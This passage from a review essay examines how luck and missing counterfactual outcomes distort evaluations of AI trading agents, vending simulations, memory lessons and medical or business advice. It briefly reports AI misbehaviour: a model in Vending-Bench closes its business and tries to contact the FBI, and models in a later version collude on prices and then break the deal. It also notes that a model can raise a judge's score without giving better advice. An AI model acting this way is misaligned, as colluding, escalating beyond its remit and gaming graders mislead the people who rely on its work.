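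STOCKBENCH allows a different check because Chen and colleagues ran each model three times. Kimi-K2 ranked first, with an average return of 1.9% and a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. GPT-OSS-120B ranked second from last, with an average return of −0.9% and a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The gap of 2.8 points is only about 1.1 standard errors. Other models varied much less. The larger Qwen3 reasoning model beat GPT-5 by 2.2 points, or about four standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance differences between runs.

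But all three runs covered the same four months, so they can't show how much a result depended on that market. A model that led in every run might not lead in another period. Chen and colleagues also compared a falling market in early 2025 with a rising one later that year, and GPT-OSS-120B went from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

In Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini averaged $907. But o3-mini made a profit in four of its five runs and Sonnet in three, so Sonnet's lead came from a few very good runs. Backlund and Petersson do not list every run, but their figures imply that the gap is at most 1.8 standard errors. With five runs per model, it would have to be about 2.7 to be statistically significant.

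Researchers can rerun a simulation as often as they can afford, which is a big advantage over a live market. Much of the variation in Vending-Bench comes from the models' behaviour. In its shortest run, Sonnet wrongly believed its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, decided to close the business and then tried to contact the FBI about the $2 daily fee. An owner would want such failures to lower the model's score, not to be averaged out as noise.

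According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the successor test covers a full simulated year, and its headline score is again an average of five runs. In a 2026 version, three models ran competing machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, and that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. A model's result in this version depends partly on which rivals it faces, so the ranking might not hold against other models.

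### Taking the market out of the score

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate skill from luck in trading. Wang backtested six models on 56 large US shares in three periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. The models made decisions every five trading days, 43 to 50 times per run, and Wang analysed 91 runs.

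Two runs of the same model over the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. By the sample-size formula, telling apart two models with a true gap of 8.7 points would take about five runs of each, and a gap of two points would take more than 80. Even then, the runs would show only which model did better in that particular market. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) describes even larger swings, with the same model's Sharpe ratio ranging from −1 to +2 on identical data. It instead has models write trading strategies as code, which can then be tested on many assets.

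Wang also removes the part of each return that came from broad market movements. The method fits a straight-line relationship between a portfolio's daily returns and four common sources of return:

return = α + β₁(market) + β₂(company size) + β₃(growth) + β₄(momentum) + noise

Wang measures the portfolio's return and the market's return against that of a safe asset. The other three sources are differences in return between groups of shares, such as the return on small companies minus that on the S&P 500. The β terms measure how strongly the portfolio moved with each source. The average return left over is α, or *alpha*, which might come from picking good shares.

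In 2022, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 0.4% while a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 18.6%. The model's alpha was −0.5% a year, so its lead over the fund was not evidence of skill. It had kept part of its money out of shares, and the shares it held were weighted away from the growth companies that fell most.

No run had a significant alpha. For a single run this is weak evidence, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year and only an alpha of about 14% would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is a more precise estimate. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so these models probably had no useful skill at picking large US shares from public prices and news.

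Judging individual trades gives a much larger sample than judging final balances. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a randomly chosen company from the same sector on the same day. Runs with no skill should average the 50th percentile of these random alternatives, and the models averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, so a contest that published only the top seven would have looked like strong evidence of skill.

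Wang recommends ranking two models only when the gap between them is larger than the spread across seeds, and publishing alpha alongside returns. In *The New Quant*, Fu (2025) similarly asks researchers to report trading costs, Sharpe ratios and the largest fall in value.

### Agents that learn from their own luck

Some agents write down lessons from past tasks and read them before the next one. If they judge their decisions by results, bad luck on one task could lead them to make worse decisions on later ones. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested this with 11 models in October 2026, after publicly registering the method and analysis.

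The study used 256 invented situations, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. In a log of 180 to 365 past runs per tool, one tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. With that many runs, one more result should hardly change anyone's estimate of a tool's reliability. For example, if a tool has succeeded in 216 of 240 runs, another failure lowers its success rate from 90.0% to 89.6%.

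Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent chose either the better or the worse tool, and set its outcome independently of the choice. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A new session of the same model received the full log, the previous result and one item from memory, and named the tool it would use first next time.

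The table shows how often the models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Item in memory | Chose the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written from the failure | 11.6% |

It took both the failure and the lesson to change the models' choices, even though the lesson added no evidence the models didn't already have. The failure alone was not enough, since the models were told about it in every session in the table. When the same lesson followed a reported success, they chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

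In half the situations, the log included a note that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points with the note and 18 without it. Models with an irrelevant fact in memory almost never switched, even though without the note they had as much reason as models given the lesson to treat a failure as a possible sign that the tool had developed a fault.

Lucky successes did no comparable harm. After the worse tool had succeeded by luck, models with the matching lesson chose it 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for models with an irrelevant fact. The asymmetry may arise because ReasoningBank's instructions for failures call for recovery procedures. In three examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson was to switch tools after an error during a task, and the model applied it to its first choice on the next task. Nakayashiki did not measure how often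 this happened.

Models also varied widely around this average. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after reading a lesson it had written about a chance failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson by Opus correctly described a single failure as "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

These were simple choices between two tools, and each model read one lesson once. An agent that keeps working might correct a bad lesson after a few more results, or might stop using the better tool and never get the results that would correct it. The study does not show which is more common.

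Nakayashiki tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first was to have the model judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew before the outcome, the standard that Baron and Hershey's participants failed to apply. This reduced the rate of worse choices from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second was to use the same instructions after successes as after failures, and to have the model say so if nothing needed to change. This reduced the rate to 3.1%, although Mistral Large 4 still chose the worse tool about 15% of the time.

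## Outcomes of the options that were not taken

Calculating regret in hindsight requires knowing how the other options would have turned out. This is easy for small investments. Someone who puts $10,000 into Nvidia can look up afterwards what $10,000 in Disney would have earned, because the order is too small to move either price. The DeLLMa fruit problems are similar because USDA publishes the average revenue of every fruit, whichever one a particular farmer plants.

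In most other fields, only the chosen option has a visible result. A doctor who operates on a patient never learns how the same patient would have done on medication, and a bank that refuses a loan doesn't find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. The results that the untaken options would have had are called *counterfactual outcomes*.

Such records contain the outcome of a model's recommendation only when the doctor did the same thing. Any benchmark built from them therefore lacks outcomes for the cases where the model disagrees with the doctor, which are the only cases in which following the model would have changed anything.

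### Selective labels

Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that it arises because the data for testing a new decision system come from the system it is supposed to improve. Lakkaraju and co-authors named the problem in 2017, and Kleinberg and co-authors studied it in 2018 using bail decisions in New York City. Both groups worked with ordinary prediction algorithms, not language models.

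A bail judge decides whether to release a defendant or keep them in jail until trial. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether they came back. If the judge jails the defendant, nobody learns whether they would have. Researchers can therefore check an algorithm's predictions only for released defendants, who may differ from jailed ones in ways the files don't record. Suppose judges release young defendants only when a parent comes to court. The young defendants in the data will then have a good record of returning, and an algorithm given their age but not who was in the courtroom will wrongly treat youth as a sign of low risk.

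The two groups used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If cases reach judges roughly at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can start with the people lenient judges released and have the algorithm jail the riskiest of them until its release rate equals that of a strict judge. The outcome of everyone still free is known, so researchers can compare the result with the strict judge's. Kleinberg and co-authors estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

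This method gives no information about defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed. Bail is also simpler than medicine. Jail prevents the failure to appear that the judge is worried about, so each defendant has only one unknown outcome, while a patient given one of five possible treatments has four.

### Advice and survival in a liver cancer registry

In *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma treatment*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to judge treatment advice by how long patients lived. They used a national Korean registry of people with hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. After excluding incomplete records, they had 13,614 patients diagnosed between 2008 and 2020.

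The researchers gave ChatGPT 4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, all now old models, each patient's recorded facts, such as blood tests, the size and number of tumours, and general fitness. They also supplied the American and European treatment guidelines from the time of the diagnosis. Each model named one treatment per patient, and two liver specialists judged whether it matched the treatment the patient had received. The patients' doctors had not seen the models' advice.

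Yang and colleagues then compared survival between patients whose treatment matched the advice and patients whose treatment did not. The table gives *hazard ratios*, which are the death rate among matched patients divided by the death rate among unmatched patients, adjusted for other recorded differences. A ratio below 1 means matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Model | Treatments that matched | Early stage | Intermediate stage | Advanced stage |
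|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 31.1% | 0.743 | 1.008 | 1.650 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 32.7% | 0.902 | 1.150 | 1.586 |
| Claude 3.5 | 26.8% | 0.849 | 1.058 | 1.483 |

Patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's recommendation died at a 26% lower rate than other patients in early liver cancer, but at a 65% higher rate in advanced cancer. These differences don't show that doctors should follow ChatGPT in early cancer or ignore it in advanced cancer, because the doctors had reasons for choosing different treatments for different patients.

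ChatGPT often recommended surgery for early disease. Its most common disagreements with doctors involved 843 patients who had instead received chemoembolisation, which blocks a tumour's blood supply and delivers drugs to it, and 839 whose tumours had been destroyed with heat. Surgery is dangerous for someone whose liver is failing. Patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's recommendation were on average three years older than those whose treatment matched it, and their blood tests showed weaker livers. Patients fit for surgery would probably have lived longer than the others on any treatment.

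The pattern reversed in advanced disease, where the models mostly recommended drugs or *best supportive care*, which relieves symptoms without treating the cancer. Doctors often gave chemoembolisation instead to patients whose livers still worked well. The cancer had spread beyond the liver in 62% of the patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT's advice, compared with 24% of the others. Some matched patients were so ill that both the doctor and the model chose supportive care.

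The registry records these differences, so Yang and colleagues could adjust for them. But it doesn't record where a tumour was, whether a surgeon could have removed it, what the patient wanted, or how well the patient could tolerate complications, all of which the doctors could consider. Two patients who look identical in the registry may have received different treatments because one had a tumour beside a major blood vessel, and the tumour's position could also have affected how long that patient lived.

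One of the researchers' checks also supports this. Among patients who had the same treatment, those for whom a model had recommended it did not consistently live longer than average. They should have if the models were good at picking the right patients for each treatment.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They note that their study is retrospective, uses one country's registry, has no random assignment or scans, and covers a period before several newer treatments. They attribute the survival differences to differences between patients rather than to the quality of the models, and say the study cannot establish cause and effect. But they also conclude that the models lack the awareness of context needed for complex cases. That may be true, but the survival figures are not good evidence for it.

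### A useless treatment that appears to save lives

An example shows how large this error can be. Suppose 100 patients have a mild form of a disease and 100 have a severe form. With or without treatment, 90% of the mild patients and 50% of the severe ones survive, so the treatment has no effect on survival. Doctors give it to 80 of the mild patients and 20 of the severe ones, perhaps because it is hard on the body. A language model recommends it for all 200.

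| Group | Mild patients who survive | Severe patients who survive | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated (matched the advice) | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82% |
| Untreated (did not match) | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58% |

Following the model's advice appears to raise survival by 24 percentage points. If another model recommended against treating anyone, the two groups would swap labels, and following its advice would appear to lower survival by 24 points. The liver study's opposite results in early and advanced disease could have arisen in the same way, if the models recommended what doctors gave to fitter patients at one stage and to sicker patients at the other.

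*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects the comparison if the records include severity. The probability that a doctor chooses an action, given the recorded facts, is called its *propensity*. Each patient receives a weight of 1 divided by the propensity of the treatment that he or she actually had. Treated mild patients have a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, so 80 of them stand for all 100 mild patients. Treated severe patients have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so 20 of them stand for all 100 severe ones. Survival with treatment is then

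(72 × 1.25 + 10 × 5) / 200 = 70%

and survival without treatment is

(18 × 5 + 40 × 1.25) / 200 = 70%.

If the records do not include severity, every patient seems to have had a 50% chance of treatment, so all the weights equal 2 and the figures stay at 82% and 58%.

Real records are usually in between. Suppose the registry records severity, but incorrectly for a fifth of the mild patients and a fifth of the severe ones. Weighting by recorded severity gives survival of 79% with treatment and 61% without. This removes only about a quarter of the false difference, even though it perfectly balances recorded severity between the two groups.

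### Estimating the results of following a model

A hospital wants to know how its patients would do on average if doctors followed the model, compared with how they do now. Comparing matched with unmatched patients does not directly answer this, even when the two groups are alike. Estimating the results of one way of making decisions from records of decisions made another way is called *off-policy evaluation*. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual methods into three families.

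For case i, let xᵢ be the recorded facts, aᵢ the action taken and yᵢ the realised utility. Let p(a|x) be the propensity of action a, and let π(a|x) be the probability that the model recommends it. Inverse-probability weighting estimates the average utility of following the model as

V = (1/n) Σᵢ [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] yᵢ

If the model always gives the same answer for the same case, π is either 1 or 0. Every case in which the model disagreed with the doctor then has a weight of zero. At the match rates in the liver study, that would discard at least two-thirds of the patients.

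The *direct method* instead fits a statistical model q(x,a) that predicts the utility of any action from past cases, and averages its predictions for the recommended actions:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q(xᵢ,a)

This uses every case, but any error in the predictions goes straight into the result. A *doubly robust* estimator starts with the predictions and uses weighting to correct them:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ { Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) q(xᵢ,a) + [π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / p(aᵢ|xᵢ)] (yᵢ − q(xᵢ,aᵢ)) }

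In the example, suppose q ignores severity and predicts 82% survival for every treated patient. That is 8 points too low for mild patients and 32 points too high for severe ones. With the right propensities, the correction is (80 × 1.25 × 0.08 − 20 × 5 × 0.32) / 200 = −0.12, which lowers the estimate to the true 70%. If q is right but the propensities are wrong, q's errors average zero within each severity group, so the estimate is still 70%. With a large enough sample, the method therefore needs only q or the propensities to be right.

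All three methods assume *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that among cases with the same recorded facts, the choice of action is unrelated to how each case would have turned out. Double robustness does not help when this assumption fails, because a fact missing from the records is missing from both q and p. If neither includes severity, the estimate in the example is 82%.

In their analysis of ChatGPT, Yang and colleagues used weighting and a doubly robust method as well as ordinary adjustment. They estimated each patient's probability of receiving matching treatment, trimmed the most extreme 1% of weights at each end, and confirmed that the recorded characteristics were closely balanced afterwards.

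| Method | Early stage | Advanced stage |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.626 | 2.271 |
| Adjustment for recorded differences | 0.743 | 1.650 |
| Weighting | 0.847 | 1.513 |
| Doubly robust | 0.789 | 1.571 |

Every correction moves the hazard ratios towards 1, removing between about a third and two-thirds of the difference on a logarithmic scale. A large part of the original gap was therefore due to who received which treatment. The rest could be a real effect of the treatments or due to facts that the registry lacks, as with the misrecorded severity in the example.

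In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence* (Lu, Miller and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised a statistical model's recommendations for either high-flow oxygen through the nose or ventilation through a mask in 1,261 intensive-care cases. Among patients for whom Claude recommended nasal oxygen, 46 of the 188 who received it (24%) later needed a ventilator with a breathing tube, compared with 9 of the 17 who received a mask instead (53%).

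Three intensive-care physicians reviewed 20 of Claude's recommendations and agreed overall with 13. They mentioned patients who were vomiting blood or confused, for whom a mask can be unsafe. Lu and colleagues say doctors often have to check for such problems at the bedside because they are not easy to find in the records. Doctors would have considered these problems when choosing a treatment, and the same problems could also affect whether a patient ends up on a ventilator. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call their comparisons exploratory.

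The weighting methods also need *overlap*, meaning doctors must sometimes have taken each recommended action in similar cases. If no severe patient was ever treated, we cannot learn from the data how severe patients respond to treatment. Rare treatment is nearly as bad. If doctors had treated only 2 of the 100 severe patients, the two would each have a weight of 50, and the 82 treated patients would provide about as much information as eight equally weighted ones. Trimming the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but moves it back towards the misleading raw figure. The direct method still produces an answer without overlap, but only by extrapolating from patients who may be quite different.

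### Scoring business advice by its estimated effects

*GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues, 2026) applied a doubly robust method to free-text advice. The researchers, at the software company Intuit, trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to recommend ways for a business to raise its gross profit. During training, Claude Opus 4.5 scored the recommendations against a checklist. A model can learn to raise its scores without giving better advice, so the researchers also wanted a test based on what had happened to real businesses.

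Another language model assigned each recommendation to one of 60 standard business actions, or to none. For each action, the researchers used past records to estimate its effect on gross-profit growth over a year, compared with taking a different action from the list. They estimated this effect separately for ten groups of businesses, ranked by how likely they were to take the action, and dropped groups with too little data. Each new recommendation then received the average effect for its action and group.

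| Model | Judge's score out of 10 | Estimated effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 9.51 | 0.0228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.37 | 0.0104 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.98 | −0.0025 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.95 | 0.0082 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.71 | 0.0028 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.46 | 0.0170 |

The trained model came first on both measures, with an estimated effect of about 2.3 percentage points of growth. The untrained version came last in the judge's ranking but second on estimated effect. Ben Shoham and colleagues take this as evidence that the two measures capture different things. They are probably right, but the second may not capture business value. Biased estimates of each action's effect would also produce a ranking different from the judge's.

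Such bias could arise if an owner hired staff because a large order was about to come in. Profits would rise after the hiring, but because of the order. Financial records from before the order would not show why the owner hired, so a model that often recommended hiring would get credit for profits that came from the order.

The confidence intervals do not account for errors in the table of estimated effects. Ben Shoham and colleagues calculated them from five runs of each model, using the same table every time, so they show only how much a model's score varies with the businesses in the sample and the advice the model gives in each run. If the table overstates the effect of one popular action, every model that favours that action will score too high in all five runs.

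The score also doesn't reflect most of a recommendation's details. Suppose one model advises a shop to cut its spending with a supplier by 5% and another advises a 60% cut. If both count as the same action, they get the same estimated effect, though the larger cut might leave the shop without stock. The method also leaves out advice that fits none of the 60 actions, which could include some of the most original suggestions.

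Ben Shoham and colleagues, who had no randomised experiments to use, treat the estimates as a way to rank models, not as proof that the advice would raise profits. They recommend reading the two scores together.

### Counterfactual outcomes written by a model

Some researchers have asked language models to fill in the missing outcomes. An early attempt, *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024; not the Yang who wrote the liver study), used GPT-3.5 to predict how loans from the online lender LendingClub would have turned out at different interest rates. The prompt described the loan, the borrower and what had actually happened, and included a prediction from a statistical model of repayment.

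Yang points out that nobody can directly check predictions of counterfactual outcomes. He first tested GPT-3.5 on the real outcomes of 10,000 loans. Its predictions explained at most 2.8% of the variation in returns, compared with 3.5% for a standard machine-learning method. He treats success at this task as necessary but not sufficient for predicting counterfactual outcomes.

About 12.3% of the real loans ended in default. At the alternative interest rates, which were only 0.2 percentage points lower on average, GPT-3.5 predicted that 9.7% would default, while the statistical model predicted 6.2%. Yang considers the drop predicted by the statistical model rather high and suggests that GPT-3.5 corrected the mistake. But GPT-3.5's prediction might also be wrong, and neither prediction can be checked because the loans' outcomes at the alternative rates were never observed.

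Yang checked whether the predictions were plausible. A borrower who defaulted should also have defaulted at a higher interest rate, and GPT-3.5's predictions followed this rule 85.3% of the time. In the other cases, it predicted that the borrower would have repaid the more expensive loan, so some of the predicted fall in defaults came from implausible answers. The newer GPT-4o followed the rule every time on a smaller sample, but its predictions could still be wrong.

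Mandyam and colleagues found a way to test model-written outcomes against real ones, using hospital records of patients who had received potassium or sodium through a drip. Language models predicted what a patient's blood level would have been after a different dose, and a formula converted each prediction into a score from 0 to 1, with any level in the normal range scoring 1. The researchers added these scores to the real data and fitted the direct method's prediction model to both.

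For the hardest test, they fitted that model on patients who had received low doses and used it to estimate the average score of patients who had received high doses. They then measured the error against the high-dose patients' known results. Adding the model-written outcomes reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. When they instead used women's records to estimate men's results, there was little room for improvement because doctors had given men and women similar doses.

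Adding more predictions helped, but the improvement levelled off after about 700 for potassium and 500 for sodium. Averaging the predictions of two language models was no better than using the best model alone.

These conditions were favourable because doctors understand well how the body responds to potassium and sodium, and a single blood test a few hours later shows the result. Mandyam and colleagues say that more complex outcomes still need testing. Using one language model to judge another's advice is also risky. If both models wrongly rate a treatment as effective, the first will recommend it and the second will predict good outcomes that appear to support the recommendation.

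### Giving the advice at random

Random assignment removes the need to guess why people received different treatments. If doctors in the earlier example had decided by tossing a coin, about 50 mild and 50 severe patients would have received the treatment, and about 70% of both the treated and the untreated would have survived. The comparison would be fair even if nobody had recorded severity.

Benchmark designers could take cases from past randomised trials. If a trial assigned patients to two treatments with equal probability, every propensity is one half, and inverse propensity weighting gives an unbiased estimate of how its patients would have done on a model's advice. But a trial compares only a few treatments and often excludes the complicated patients for whom advice would be most useful.

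Researchers can also randomise the advice itself. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy of evidence that begins with tests on past data. The second level is silent trials, in which a model runs during real care but nobody sees its output, and the third is randomised comparisons with normal care.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has taken part in two large studies of this last kind. Its AI Consult tool used GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it found. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic.

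Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients responded. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

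*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which began a few days after the first study ended and used patient outcomes as its main measure. The trial randomised 103 clinicians and analysed the results of 9,347 patients. An expert panel decided which patients had treatment failure within 14 days. The table compares the odds of each result with and without the tool, adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians.

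| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis rated appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Treatment plan rated appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or admission to hospital | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The ratings clearly improved, as they had in the earlier study, but patients' health did not clearly improve. Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%). The adjusted figure favours the tool, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the tool group but 9% of the other group.

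The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect was between 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and one more. By the same calculation as for comparing two advisers, detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients in each group, more than twice as many as the trial had. Patients who share a clinician are not fully independent, which would raise the number needed.

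Ratings might improve more than health for several reasons. About 98% of patients had no treatment failure, with or without the tool, so most mistakes in these clinics probably have no visible effect within two weeks. The raters also worked from written notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could raise the ratings without changing the care as much. Among patients with a fever, 42% received the correct antibiotic treatment with the tool and 46% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so the tool did have some effect on prescribing.

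Both studies tested the effect of offering clinicians advice, which is different from the effect of always following it. In the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases with a red alert and considered the tool's advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and ignored it in 23%. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer serious alerts unresolved than clinicians who could not see them, and Penda responded with coaching and feedback.

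Deaths and hospital admissions would be more meaningful measures than expert ratings, but only 31 occurred among the trial's patients. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in events this rare.

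## Expert opinion, model judges and predictions used as labels

Most benchmark designers cannot run a trial that large, and some cannot wait for outcomes. They instead use labels such as experts' choices, the treatment a guideline recommends, another model's rating or a predicted outcome. These labels can all be useful, but none directly measures how well the advice would work.

### Agreement with a hospital's specialists

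At CHA Bundang Medical Center in South Korea, a board of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists plans treatment for cancers of the liver, bile ducts and pancreas. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested four models, all since superseded, on 107 cases. They gave each model every case four times, as a summary based on documents from before the board met. The model chose between surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, surveillance and further tests, and the researchers used the board's decision as the label.

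| Model | Agreement, first answer | Agreement, average of four answers | Cohen's kappa, first answer | Repeat answers that differed from the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 64.3% | 0.43 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 62.9% | 0.37 | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.4% | 0.29 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 59.3% | 0.12 | 28% |
| Always "chemotherapy" | 72.0% | 72.0% | 0 | 0% |

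The last row is not from the study. The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would agree with it 72% of the time. GPT-4o's first answers beat that program by one case, and only Gemini beat it on average.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each answer. The program scores zero because it agrees with the board exactly as often as chance would predict. GPT-4o scores 0.43, so its answers carried information about which patients the board would send for surgery. But kappa, like exact match, doesn't account for how serious each mistake is.

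The ranking also depends on which answer counts as the model's recommendation. When Jo and colleagues used each model's most common answer instead of its first, Gemini moved from third place to first, with 74.5%. They also sorted each plan by its first treatment, so if the board recommended immediate surgery and a model recommended chemotherapy to shrink the tumour before surgery, that counted as a disagreement.

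Jo and colleagues did not look at what happened to the patients, so the study can't show who was right when a model and the board disagreed. In 17 cases, all four models gave first answers that differed from the board's decision. The odds of such a disagreement were about ten times higher when the board had low confidence, although only seven cases fell into that group and the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 69. These may be hard cases that the models got wrong, or cases in which several treatments were reasonable and the board had to pick one.

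Measuring agreement with experts also can't show that a model is better than they are. Suppose a board picks the treatment with the higher expected utility in 80% of cases. A model that always picked the better treatment would score 80%, while a model that copied all the board's choices, including its mistakes, would score 100%.

Still, a board like this one is a sensible reference for catching serious errors. Its members may know things about a patient that a written summary leaves out, and they can correct one another. In each of the 31 cases where surgeons judged the tumour impossible to remove, at least one of the four models agreed with the board. A model that often recommended surgery for such patients would be flawed regardless of their outcomes.

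### Guidelines as the answer key

A guideline depends less on the habits of one hospital. *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) built a lung cancer benchmark on the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American organisation. Thirteen physicians, twelve of them board-certified oncologists, read the notes of 121 patients and traced each patient's path through the guideline's decision tree to a treatment recommendation. The best models, o3 and GPT-5 at medium effort, reached the same recommendation in 36.4% of cases.

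To measure how often experts agree, the researchers gave 11 of the cases to two oncologists, who chose the same treatment in seven (63.6%). A model as good as a second oncologist might therefore score about 64%, not 100%. With only 11 cases, though, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 85%.

The two oncologists resolved two of the four disagreements by discussion. One arose because an oncologist had staged a tumour incorrectly, and the other because the two had made different assumptions about the patient's history. The remaining two disagreements were about whether past care had followed the guideline, and the researchers dropped those cases. Only one oncologist read each of the other patients' notes, so the labels probably still contain some similar mistakes.

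Unell and colleagues argue against using the treatment a patient received as the label, because it may reflect the patient's wishes, the drugs available or the hospital's rules. Their labels still depend partly on the treatment received, because the oncologists were told to record the path the patient's care had followed and mark it as non-compliant if it departed from the guideline. They were told to add the recommended next steps only where treatment had not got that far.

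*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two kinds of label. Its benchmark has 1,586 questions about what NCCN guidelines recommend and 419 about what doctors did in published case reports of colorectal cancer. For 35.7% of the guideline questions and 66.4% of the case-report questions, none of the nine models tested answered correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that journals prefer unusual cases, so a model that recommends standard care will often fail to match the report. The case-report score is therefore weak evidence of whether a model's advice is good.

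Two oncologists checked the program's grades for a sample of 225 of these answers and agreed closely with them (weighted kappas of 0.94 and 0.79). This shows that the program grades answers much as an oncologist would, but it doesn't measure how often oncologists agree with each other about treatment.

Scoring against a guideline can also reward a model for declining to choose yet, which scoring by a treatment's outcome cannot. In 348 of the questions, the correct answer is to ask for a missing fact. For example, a doctor should find out whether a colorectal tumour has certain mutations before prescribing a drug that targets the protein EGFR. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments three to five times as often as the other seven models, without scoring higher overall. A score based on outcomes would not have counted these commitments as errors if the patients had happened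 to do well.

The best argument for guideline labels is that guidelines draw on average results from studies of many patients, so their recommendations are closer to the best action in expectation than anything we can learn from one patient's survival. Unell and colleagues also cite studies in which patients who received guideline treatment lived longer. That evidence is weaker, because fitter patients may be more likely to get the recommended treatment, as probably happened in the Korean liver cancer registry. Guidelines are also written for typical patients, so a frail patient who values time at home over a longer life may have good reasons to refuse the recommended treatment.

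### Experts' reasoning as the label

Most business decisions have no guideline. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) instead records how an expert would read the situation. In each of its 223 tasks, most of them drawn from real incidents, the obvious reading leads to bad advice. In one, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a 60-day ban on talking to other buyers. A model might calculate whether the price is fair. The expert reading is that the buyer probably thinks the company is worth more than the offer, and that the deadline is meant to stop the owners from finding out.

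For each task, the notes set out the expert's reasoning, the key insight and the mistakes that a model is likely to make. Three language models then drafted scoring criteria from these notes, and Maloo chose among them. The result is 15 yes-or-no questions per task. Five are mandatory, and failing any of them gives a score of zero. A response that passes all five scores

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the proportions of two further sets of five criteria that it meets. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each criterion separately without seeing the rest.

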